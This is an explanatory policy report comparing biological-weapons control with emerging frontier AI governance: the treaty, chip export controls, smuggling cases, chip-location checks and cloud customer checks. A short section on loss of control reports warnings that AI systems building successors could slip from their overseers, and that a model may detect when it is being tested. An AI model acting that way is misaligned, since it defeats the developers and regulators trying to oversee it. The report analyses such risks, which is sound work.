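# Whether frontier AI governance is forming a distributed web of prevention

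## What a web of prevention is and how the idea could apply to AI

A web of prevention is a set of overlapping measures, run by different bodies, that together aim to stop a harm no single measure can reliably stop. The idea comes from biological weapons control, where the measures include a treaty, export controls, laboratory security, disease surveillance, criminal law and the education of scientists. Governments and companies are now adopting several kinds of rules for the most capable AI systems, but it is an open question whether those rules work together in the same way or merely exist side by side.

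### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975, bans the development, production, stockpiling and acquisition of biological weapons. Comoros and Kiribati joined in 2025, bringing the membership to 190 states, according to *Biological weapons and health security threats* from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, the BWC has no standing organisation to inspect sites. Its members hold review conferences, exchange information voluntarily and, if they suspect a violation, consult one another or complain to the UN Security Council.

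Checking compliance would be hard in any case, because the materials and equipment for a biological weapon are also used in medicine and industry. The treaty therefore bans agents in types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". According to *Putting Teeth in the Biological Weapons Convention* in Issues in Science and Technology, this test of purpose makes compliance extremely difficult to assess.

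The Soviet Union continued an offensive weapons programme after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, even though it was one of the three states that hold the treaty's official texts. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged this in early 1992 (Pearson and Roberts, 2001, *Defending Against Biological Attack*), after defectors had exposed what the treaty's own procedures had missed. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) uses the case to warn against agreements that depend on states reporting on themselves.

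From 1995 BWC members tried to fill the gap by negotiating a protocol, a legally binding supplement to the treaty. They modelled it on the chemical convention, so states would declare relevant facilities and an international organisation would inspect them. By July 2001 the chairman of the talks, Tibor Tóth, had proposed a 218-page text, down from 343 pages, according to USINFO (2001), a US government information service. More than 50 of the roughly 55 participating states backed it as the basis for a final decision, according to Pearson, Dando and Sims (2002) in *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference*. On 25 July the US ambassador, Donald Mahley, rejected the text and ruled out any amended version.

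Whitehair and Brugger set out his reasons in detail in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*. He objected that inspectors might learn American companies' trade secrets and the details of American biodefence work, while a cheating state could hide its weapons work in facilities it had no duty to declare. Pearson and colleagues replied that nobody had offered the protocol as a cure-all, only as one more tool. They argued that its procedures for following up odd or incomplete declarations would make cheating harder, and that the national criminal laws it required would hamper terrorists as well as states. The disagreement was partly about the standard to apply, since Washington asked whether inspections would catch a determined cheat and its critics asked whether they would improve the odds of catching one. The idea of a web of prevention depends on taking the critics'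 standard seriously.

It is a little unclear how isolated the United States was. An official close to the talks told Whitehair and Brugger that it was the only opponent, but Feakes, Rappert and McLeish (2007) write in *A Web of Prevention* that a number of other states were more quietly opposed. Brugger reported in *BWC Conference Suspended After Controversial End* that the US delegation proposed ending the negotiating process in December 2001, and that the treaty's review conference broke off on its last day.

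The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) still has no verification regime. A working group on strengthening the treaty ended 2025 in procedural deadlock. In September of that year, President Trump announced a plan for an AI system to verify compliance with the BWC. But as Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention* points out, such a system cannot create a verification regime that the members have not agreed to.

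### From deterrence to prevention

It would be natural to suppose that specialists invented the web because inspections had failed. In fact the web came first. In 1993 Graham Pearson, then head of the British chemical and biological defence establishment at Porton Down, wrote that no arms-control regime "is guaranteed to be wholly effective", and proposed to surround arms control with other measures in a "web of deterrence". Feakes and colleagues give its four elements:

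1. comprehensive, verifiable and global arms control for chemical and biological weapons;
2. broad monitoring and control of exports;
3. effective defences and protective measures;
4. determined national and international responses to the acquisition or use of such weapons.

Verifiable arms control is the first of the four elements on Pearson's list, and he included the other three to complement it. His proposal therefore does not show that a field can manage without inspections.

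The elements were meant to persuade a government or group considering such a weapon that it was not worth having. As Pearson and Roberts describe it, vaccines, masks and detectors make an attack less useful. Controls and inspections make secret work more likely to be discovered, and the prospect of sanctions or armed intervention makes discovery more dangerous. No single element has to be decisive if their combined effect is enough to dissuade.

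Between the 1993 and 2001 versions of their list, the second element expanded from exports to the handling, storage and use of dangerous pathogens. The first became a "strong international prohibition regime", without the word "verifiable". The omission hardly reflected a change of view on verification, since a few months later Pearson was defending the inspection protocol against its American critics.

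During the 1990s, Feakes and colleagues write, governments concentrated almost exclusively on strengthening the treaty. After the protocol failed and the attacks of September 2001 turned attention to terrorism, governments pursued more partial measures. One was UN Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004, which obliges every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of the hands of non-state groups. The United States, which had rejected inspections, proposed national criminal laws, a UN procedure for investigating suspicious outbreaks and a code of ethics for bioscientists.

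The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gave the phrase its present form. It launched a public appeal in September 2002, partly because of the stalemate over the treaty. "The world cannot afford the luxury of waiting for an end to the impasse," its head of weapons issues, Peter Herby, said in remarks quoted in Swissinfo's *ICRC targets biological weapons*. The ICRC's August 2003 brochure, *Biotechnology, Weapons and Humanity*, explains that a "web of prevention" was at the core of the appeal. Pearson had written mainly about what governments should do, whereas the ICRC addressed scientists, doctors, biotechnology executives and even parents. It complained that people who could help tended to look only at their own part of the problem, such as the treaty, laboratory safety or disease surveillance, and seldom acted together. The web therefore came to mean a way of working together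 as well as a list of measures. The ICRC still supported the treaty and urged citizens to press their governments to join it.

### Accidents and attacks

Pearson's web dealt with deliberate harm, and a later version that he helped to write also covers accidents. *The vital importance of a web of prevention* (Novossiolova, Whitby and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes biosafety, which seeks to prevent the unintentional release of pathogens and toxins, from biosecurity, which seeks to prevent their deliberate release and misuse. For example, biosafety measures are meant to stop a technician from catching a virus through a torn glove, and biosecurity measures are meant to stop the technician from stealing a vial of it. The paper also puts naturally occurring disease under biosafety.

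Separate institutions grew up around biosecurity and biosafety. Biosecurity has the BWC, export controls, counter-terrorism measures and the physical protection of laboratories. Biosafety has public health and food safety rules, agreements on genetically modified organisms, and standards for handling and shipping dangerous material. Novossiolova and colleagues want the two to interact continuously because when an outbreak begins, nobody may know whether its origin was natural, accidental or deliberate, and sometimes nobody ever finds out. Surveillance and emergency response have to work regardless. Some measures serve both purposes. ISO 35001, an international standard for managing biological risk in laboratories, exists to control hazards, but following it also makes a laboratory harder to steal from.

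### Four tests

None of these writers set a standard for when a collection of measures amounts to a web, but their work suggests four tests. These tests have no official standing.

1. Do the measures cover every stage of the route to harm?
2. Does one measure catch what another misses?
3. Does information pass between the bodies in charge?
4. Do the measures serve a shared prohibition?

*Complementarity of International Instruments in the Field of Biosecurity* (Vennis, Boskovic and colleagues, 2022) provides a worked example of the coverage test. It compares the World Health Organization's health regulations, the BWC and Resolution 1540 requirement by requirement under five headings: prevention, prohibition and penalties, detection, response, and international cooperation. It found that a state that had carried out the health regulations in full would still lack a comprehensive system of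 export controls and laws against proliferation, and a health ministry with a perfect score on the regulations would have had no reason to notice these gaps.

The second test follows from Pearson's premise that any single measure can fail. For example, *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* explains that export controls are an established tool but are insufficient if only some states impose strict rules. Another measure then has to stop orders that go through countries with lax rules. A second measure adds little protection if the same trick defeats both.

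The question about information comes from the ICRC's complaint. Novossiolova and colleagues ask that disarmament officials hear promptly about developments in health, laboratory practice and the assessment of modified organisms, and that officials in those fields hear promptly about developments in disarmament.

The fourth test is the most open to dispute, because blocking a chip shipment arguably works whether or not a ban lies behind it. In biological weapons control, though, the ban gives separate controls a legal basis and a shared purpose, and frontier AI has no comparable ban. *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, 2026) matches the main functions of biological weapons control to their legal sources. Laboratory oversight rests on Articles I and IV of the BWC, export controls on Article III, and reporting on Article V. Export controls also draw support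 from Resolution 1540 and the Australia Group, an informal arrangement among countries that coordinate their export lists. A customs officer who holds back a shipment is therefore indirectly enforcing a rule that 190 states have accepted. Because the rule is shared, separate bodies know what they are all looking for and have grounds to act when they find it.

### Frontier AI, misuse and loss of control

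Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An example from April 2026 is Claude Mythos Preview, from the American developer Anthropic. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) cite it in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* when discussing companies that have experimented with more restrictive model releases.

Few companies can build frontier AI systems, because training one takes enormous computing facilities and a regular supply of advanced chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) concludes that international rules could concentrate on five to ten firms. Regulators often use the amount of computation in training as a stand-in for danger, because more computation has generally meant a more capable model. But specialised tools for biological design need far less computation than a large language model, and *Risky Business*,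 from the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), warns that they may escape rules based on computation. Rules for frontier AI therefore cover only part of what AI could add to biological risk.

The dangers fall into two groups. Misuse is harm done by people who use an AI system as a tool. The standard example is a terrorist group without trained biologists that uses a model's guidance to make a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. Shaw and colleagues consider this concern legitimate but too narrow. In the nuclear field, they expect AI to help technically advanced states more than amateurs, because amateurs struggle to obtain the materials and do the precision manufacturing.

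Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the wishes of those responsible for it, in ways they cannot readily stop or reverse. Anthropic has warned of a future in which models build their own successors. The occasional misbehaviour of present models could then compound from one generation to the next, growing more frequent and less understood "until we lose control of them", as quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Apollo Research's *Global Policy* page notes that policymakers have no uniform definition of loss of control. Apollo, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, also considers the use of advanced models inside the companies that make them a critical blind spot. Anthropic's scenario would begin there, before the public had used the model.

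Misuse of AI resembles a biosecurity problem and loss of control resembles a biosafety problem, but only loosely, partly because an AI model, unlike a germ, may be able to detect that it is being tested.

### The AI layers and their biological counterparts

Nobody appears to have applied the phrase "web of prevention" to frontier AI, though a search could have missed some uses. Similar ideas have appeared under other names. NTI's *Research Agenda for Safeguarding AI Bio Capabilities* (2024) arranges safeguards by stage, from access to computing, through training and release, to the companies that make DNA to order. The *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, includes "societal safeguards" outside the model, such as supply chain security and physical controls. Both cover the misuse of AI in biology but not loss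 of control.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* uses nuclear control as its model instead, on the grounds that frontier training is physical, scarce, expensive and easy to detect, much like the production of nuclear material and unlike work in a small laboratory. This comparison seems right for the early stages of AI development, and it suggests that inspection might be more feasible for AI than it ever was for biology. It fits the later stages less well because, as Shaw and colleagues argue, the threat from a finished model depends much less on the model itself than on who uses it, what information it can reach and what decisions people let it shape. This is close to the BWC's persistent problem of purpose.

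Most of what governments and companies have built or proposed falls into five kinds of measure, or layers. Export controls restrict who can buy advanced AI chips. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules, borrowed from banking, would require companies that rent out computing power to verify each customer's identity before serving them. Developer safety frameworks are published company policies that link dangerous capabilities to the safeguards the company will apply. Government safety institutes test advanced models, and national laws place duties on the developers.

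Some AI measures resemble their biological counterparts more closely than others. Chip controls and the Australia Group's lists both work through export licensing. A developer's framework resembles a laboratory's biosafety committee, except that the laboratory usually also answers to a regulator. Sofi (2026), in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes*, objects that AI companies now hire their own specialists in chemical weapons while remaining outside the arms control system.

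| Layer for frontier AI | Nearest biological counterpart | Stage at which it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls on AI chips | Export licensing of pathogens and dual-use equipment, on the Australia Group's lists | Chips |
| Customer checks for rented computing power | Screening of orders by companies that make DNA | Computing |
| Developer safety frameworks | Laboratories' biosafety committees and codes of conduct | Training, release and use |
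| Government testing of models | State inspection of laboratories | Release |
| National laws on frontier developers | National laws that carry out the BWC and Resolution 1540 | Training, release and use |

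## Export controls on AI chips

Export controls on AI chips require sellers to get a government licence before they send the most powerful AI processors to certain countries or companies. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the most important controls. This layer acts earliest of the five because it applies before anyone has trained a model.

### Why chips are a point of control

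Developers train frontier models on tens of thousands of specialised processors. The Californian company Nvidia designs most of them. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) manufactures nearly all the leading designs, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) makes the general case for controlling this supply. A large data centre is hard to hide, a supplier can refuse a particular buyer, and officials can count chips. A trained model is much harder to control because anyone who has a copy can duplicate it at almost no cost.

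Many of these chips never pass through the United States. The US government controls them through the foreign direct product rule, which covers certain goods made abroad with US technology. BIS kept the rule's worldwide scope for advanced chips when it rewrote other controls in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The system still depends mainly on the US government. In biological weapons control, by contrast, the members of the Australia Group agree on a common list, so one member's change of policy matters less.

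### A controlled sale, step by step

Suppose that Nvidia wants to sell its H200, a data-centre chip, to a company in China. It starts by classifying the chip according to its total processing performance (TPP), the measure of computing power in the US rules:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. Each operation is one multiplication followed by one addition, the basic step of a neural network, and the factor of 2 counts both. The bit length is the size of the numbers the chip processes. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result is used.

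Nvidia advertises about 1,979 trillion operations per second for the H200 with 16-bit numbers. That figure assumes a shortcut that skips half the work when enough of the numbers are zeros, and the export rules ignore the shortcut. Without it the speed is 989.5 trillion operations, or 494.75 trillion multiply-accumulates:

TPP = 2 × 494.75 × 16 = 15,832

With 8-bit numbers the chip runs twice as fast, but the bit length halves, so its TPP stays the same. The strictest category of control begins at a TPP of 4,800, and the H200 is well above that threshold. The threshold is 1,600 for chips that pack a lot of computing power into a small area, because otherwise a manufacturer could split one strong chip into several weak ones. The B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, has a TPP of about 36,000.

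BIS's October 2022 controls depended partly on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips, so Nvidia slowed that connection and sold the modified chips to China. In October 2023 BIS replaced the connection test with TPP. But TPP doesn't account for memory speed, which matters a great deal for running a finished model. Nvidia's H20, designed for the Chinese market, had a TPP of only 2,368 but more than four-fifths of the H200's memory speed.

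After classifying the chip, the seller checks the destination and the buyer. China belongs to Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in one of those countries, or in Macau, needs the same scrutiny even if the chips are going elsewhere. The seller must also check for prohibited uses and for buyers on the Entity List, the US government's blacklist.

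If the sale needs a licence, the seller applies to BIS, which decides together with other agencies. They almost always refuse applications subject to a "presumption of denial", and judge those subject to "case-by-case review" on their merits. For H200s going to China, an independent American laboratory must then test a sample from the shipment to confirm that the chips match the application.

The duties continue after delivery, since reselling the chips abroad, or even passing them to another company in the same country, can require a new licence. This last step is the weakest because the buyer now has the chips, and officials depend largely on records and occasional visits to know whether they are still there.

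| Buyer of an advanced AI chip, December 2026 | US licensing rule |
|---|---|
| In China or Macau, H200-class chip shipped from the United States | Case-by-case review, with conditions |
| In China or Macau, more powerful chip | Presumption of denial |
| Chinese-owned company in a third country | Presumption of denial |
| In Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil | Licence required, except for US-headquartered companies if the seller reports the sale |
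| Chinese-owned company inside the United States | Generally no licence |

### From a worldwide system to five countries

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required a licence to export advanced chips almost anywhere and sorted countries into tiers. Close allies would have had easy access, embargoed countries next to none, and most of the world something in between. A typical country in the middle tier could have imported 790 million TPP in total through 2027, or about 50,000 H200s. The rule would also have controlled the trained parameters of some advanced models.

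One purpose of the rule was to give access to countries and companies that accepted certain safety and security measures, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. No other American chip policy has come as close to using the supply of chips to encourage good practice abroad. Most of the rule's requirements were due to begin on 15 May 2025, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, after industry and allied governments protested. The rule was not formally rescinded for another eighteen months, and Morrison Foerster note that in the meantime it was unclear which parts remained valid.

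The next large change loosened the controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January 2026, moved some sales to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The change covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 is well within these limits. AMD's MI325X is also within them, though its TPP of about 20,900 is only just under the limit.

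An applicant has to meet several conditions:

- American customers must face no delay in their orders, and the exports must not take up factory capacity that would otherwise serve them.
- The total computing power of the product sent to China and Macau must not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to customers in the United States. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s at home, for example, it could send at most 500,000.
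- The chips must not go to military or intelligence users, or serve nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons programmes.
- The buyer must describe its physical security and its procedures for screening customers, and disclose remote users from China and seven other places.

The relaxation applies only to chips shipped from the United States to users in China or Macau. A Chinese company that wants the same H200 for a data centre in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial. Limiting the relaxation to these shipments gives American officials something they can inspect and count, though the distinction looks odd if the aim is to limit what Chinese developers can train. Nvidia has since stopped selling licensed H200s to China, at least for now, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

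The United States tightened its controls again in November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) added a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where the bureau found a higher-than-normal risk that buyers would divert them. It also formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule and restricted data centres abroad that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The bureau threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or a lower standing in the US export system.

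The rule took effect on 19 November without the usual comment period. Also unusually, the agency's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council, a White House body. ("Super intelligence" is the term that an executive order now prescribes for AI in these documents.) The Diffusion Rule would have covered nearly the whole world in advance, whereas the new licence requirement names five countries where the government already suspects a problem. Smugglers can move to a country that isn't listed, although the Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list.

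### How chips leak

Megaspeed, a data-centre business in Singapore, is at the centre of the current scandal. The Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026), an interview with the Council's China specialist Chris McGuire, recounts the company's history, drawing partly on New York Times reporting. In autumn 2023 the Commerce Department barred sales of advanced chips to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world. Three weeks later, a newly registered Singaporean entity took ownership of Megaspeed, and four days after that Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider.

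Megaspeed ended 2023 with $5.7 million in cash. It had no customers and no experience of running data centres, but it obtained a commitment from the Chinese technology company Alibaba and billions of dollars in financing, and it spent billions on AI chips. Sellers needed no licence because Megaspeed was Singaporean on paper. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia.

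Investigators are examining whether Megaspeed sent chips on to China, and whether it was itself a Chinese shell company, in which case its purchases needed a licence wherever the chips ended up. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it. One possible supplier was Aivres, the American affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the Entity List. Companies can sell chips to Aivres without a licence because US controls do not prohibit sales to Chinese firms inside the United States.

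Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he said (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). In his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he denied having believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips and wrote that "no company alone can stop smuggling". He did not tell senators how many chips Megaspeed had received. McGuire considers the affair a massive compliance failure whatever Nvidia knew, and thinks it shows the danger of leaving enforcement to private companies. *NVIDIA's Smuggling Problem Is Getting Worse* (Dent, 2026) reports that US officials had already found gaps in Nvidia's checks on its customers.

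Federal prosecutors have brought cases against simpler schemes. In November 2025 the Justice Department charged four people over the export of 400 older Nvidia A100 chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. It alleged that they bought the chips through a Florida company that posed as a property business. The following month it announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. According to prosecutors, others in the network used front buyers in the United States and replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. A licence requirement for Malaysia or Thailand might have made the first scheme harder, but it would have done little about the second because the sellers believed their customers were domestic.

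Estimates of the total are very uncertain. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Ferreira (2026), in *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*, puts more recent trade in the billions of dollars. At an assumed $30,000 each, $160 million buys roughly 5,000 chips, so the two prosecutions probably account for only a few per cent of the trade, although the periods differ. After the December hearings, McGuire still regarded the number of diverted chips as the main open question.

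### Checking where a chip is

The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would try to strengthen controls on the last step of the sale. According to Faisal, the Commerce Department would have to write rules for tracking advanced AI chips abroad, either by locating the chips or by monitoring inventories. Inventory monitoring is less intrusive because owners can account for their chips without changing the hardware. The strictest option, as described in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), is a "ping", in which a chip signals its location when it comes online.

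A ping can check a chip's location without relying on the chip's own report of its position. In one widely discussed method, a trusted server sends the chip a challenge, and the chip returns an answer signed with a secret key stored inside it. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the answer arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sends the challenge, the round trip is at most 3,000 kilometres, so the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Slow networks can make a chip look farther away than it is, but nobody can make it look closer without stealing the key or relaying the challenge to a genuine chip nearby. Using several servers in different places can narrow down the chip's location.

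The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America, Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had assured him in technical discussions that they could do the tracking. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account.

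Nvidia's recent conduct supports Foster to some extent. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and can indicate which country the chips are in. On 30 November 2026 it said that "neoclouds", companies whose main business is renting out AI chips, would have to use the software if they were outside the United States. So some form of tracking is feasible. It is less clear whether tracking would work on an owner who wants to deceive, because a smuggler can decline to install the software or keep a chip off the internet. Investigators would still know that something was wrong if a chip stopped reporting, which is more than they usually know now.

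A perfect ping could reveal that a chip sold to Singapore was running in Shanghai, but it would not settle the Megaspeed case. If the chip stayed in Southeast Asia and the deception was about who owned the company, the location would look normal. To detect that deception, officials would need to know who owns the buyer and who is using its computers.

Two other bills are moving through Congress with the Chip Security Act:

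- **AI Overwatch Act.** It would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. BIS already presumes denial for Blackwell chips, so the main effect would be to stop an administration from changing its mind.
- **MATCH Act.** It would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines from ASML and the Japanese company Tokyo Electron, and would give partner countries 150 days to align their own controls.

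As of 5 December 2026, Congress had enacted none of the three bills. The Overwatch Act entered the Senate's version of the annual defence bill in July, as WBIW reported in *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the package of chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His was the last approval congressional leaders needed to attach all three bills to the defence package, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. McGuire thought the bills would probably pass by the end of the year. But a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, was dropped from the previous year's defence bill after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support.

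### National advantage or safety

Critics object that chip controls serve American economic and military competition and have little to do with making AI safe. The official documents give this view considerable support. The H200 rule's stated purpose is to maintain the "technological superiority" of the United States. Two of its conditions protect American customers' supply, and none concerns whether developers test the models they train on the chips. A month before the rule, President Trump had announced that the government would take 25 per cent of the revenue from H200 sales to China. Huang's argument for selling abroad is also about American advantage, since he thinks the country is best served when the world builds its AI on American technology.

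The controls' provisions on misuse are mainly about foreign states and their armed forces. The November 2026 rule refers to the use of advanced models to develop weapons of mass destruction and carry out cyberattacks, and the H200 rule excludes chemical and biological weapons programmes. A small terrorist group that wants help with a pathogen can use a frontier model that somebody else has trained instead of training its own, so chip controls would hardly affect the group.

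Another objection is that the controls encourage China to build its own chip industry, which the United States cannot control through export licences. Beijing resents the controls and denounced the three bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). Chinese companies that cannot buy from Nvidia have a strong reason to buy from Huawei, and their orders pay for the next generation of Huawei's chips. If Chinese chips replace American ones, the United States will lose its influence over Chinese developers and much of its information about them.

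Selling more chips probably would not prevent this, though. China set up a large state fund for its semiconductor industry in 2014, years before the AI chip controls. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. The Chinese government seems to want to replace foreign chips with domestic ones whether or not the US government permits sales.

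China's harder problem is making enough chips. In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), McGuire, who favours strict controls, forecast that Huawei's chips would provide about 5 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia's in 2025, and about 2 per cent in 2027. The controls on chipmaking machines, which the MATCH Act would extend, help to keep those percentages low. So does another part of the November rule, which makes it harder for Chinese designers to use shell companies to get AI chips made by TSMC or Samsung. The evidence so far suggests that the controls have slowed China's progress towards independence, though they have also strengthened its wish for it.

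Supporters can also reply that the motive matters less than the effect. If advanced chips stay scarce outside a few countries, fewer companies can train frontier models, and governments have fewer to watch. The proposal discussed above to concentrate international rules on a handful of firms depends on that number staying small. Some evidence suggests that scarcity constrains developers. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his difficulty was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. But the controls did not stop DeepSeek from releasing a model in January 2025 that came close to the best American ones.

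The claim that export controls keep AI developers observable is weaker than the claim that they limit the number of developers. A licensed H200 comes with a named buyer, a list of certain remote users and a description of the building's security. Smuggled chips come with false papers, and Chinese-made chips need no American papers. Stricter controls increase the share of China's remaining computing power that comes from smuggled or Chinese-made chips. A government that cared mainly about visibility might therefore prefer to sell some chips under close supervision. This is the best safety argument for the H200 rule, though BIS did not make it.

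The number of developers affects the risk of loss of control because each company that trains frontier models is another place where a system might escape its overseers. Chip controls can limit that number. They do not constrain the American companies with the most chips and the most advanced models, because export law does not limit how many chips those companies may buy at home.

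## Customer checks for rented computing power

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules would require cloud companies, which rent out computing power, to find out who is using their AI chips and, in some cases, for what purpose. These rules matter to the web of prevention because a developer who cannot buy advanced chips can often rent them.

### Renting instead of buying

A company in Beijing that cannot import Nvidia's best chips can rent them over the internet from a data centre in Japan. Its engineers can upload their data and code, train a model and download the result. US export law generally allowed this until November 2026. BIS advised in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not an export, and reaffirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

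The amount of computing power involved is probably large. The brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, cites reports that China could rent computing power equal to 670,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. That would add about 60 per cent to China's advanced AI computing power in 2026, and is nearly five times the middle estimate, given above, of the number of chips smuggled into the country in 2024. The years and chip types differ, but if the reports are even roughly right, legal renting has mattered more than smuggling.

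### From banks to data centres

A bank asks a new customer for a name, an address and, if the customer is a company, its owners. It verifies the answers against documents or independent records. While the account is open, the bank watches for transactions that do not fit the customer and reports suspicious ones. In the United States, all these reports go to one agency, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, which can connect deposits made at different banks.

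A cloud company could take the same four steps, and it already has much of the information it would need. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that providers record which chips a customer uses, for how many hours and how the chips are connected, partly for billing. Software can also infer from power use and network traffic whether a customer is training an AI model. The paper cites classifiers that were right 95 per cent of the time across ten model designs. But nobody has systematically tested these classifiers on customers who disguise their work, and their accuracy falls when a customer spreads training over several providers.

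Experience in banking also gives some reason to expect only modest results from customer checks. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize less than 1 per cent of the criminal money laundered through the financial system. Large AI training runs should be easier to notice than laundered money, since they occupy hundreds or thousands of expensive chips for weeks, but a cloud company that notices one still has to work out who is behind it.

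### The proposal of January 2024

The US Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024) is the most complete American plan for know-your-customer (KYC) checks on cloud customers. It would have required every US cloud infrastructure company to run a "customer identification programme" for its foreign customers.

Before opening an account, the company would have had to collect the customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and IP addresses. It would also have had to identify the customer's beneficial owners, meaning anyone who owned at least 25 per cent of the customer or had substantial control over it. Its written procedures would have had to explain when it would refuse, restrict or close an account if it could not form a reasonable belief about who the customer was. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have needed similar programmes.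 A US company that knew a reseller had not fixed its failings would have had 30 days to end the relationship.

The proposal would also have required a US cloud company to tell the department within 15 days if it knew that a foreign customer was training a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The report would have included the expected start and end dates, the type of chip, the estimated number of operations and the customer's measures for protecting the trained model from theft. The government could have learned of some foreign training runs while they were still running. The department left the technical definition of a covered model to later rules.

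The U.S. Department of Commerce appears never to have finalised its proposal for identity checks by cloud companies. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, lists the text as proposed but not enacted. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order behind the training reports. The identity checks were based mainly on an older order that he had signed in January 2021, so a future department could revive them more easily. The 2023 order only told the department to propose the checks, so there is no record of how they perform, although Ansari describes the order as having imposed them and treats it as a working precedent.

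KYC is compulsory in one part of the system. A Chinese company that buys H200 chips under the January 2026 policy must use "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep out prohibited remote users, according to the Federal Register (2026). The latest proposal on reporting, the Cloud Security Act, is weaker than the one from 2024. Two members of the House of Representatives introduced the bill in June 2026, and it would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to the news agency IANS in *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

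### The remote-access rule of November 2026

In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule that regulates the chips inside data centres rather than treating renting as an export. Under a new provision of the export regulations, 15 CFR 744.24, anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they have "knowledge" that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to certain companies. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. BIS reviews applications case by case.

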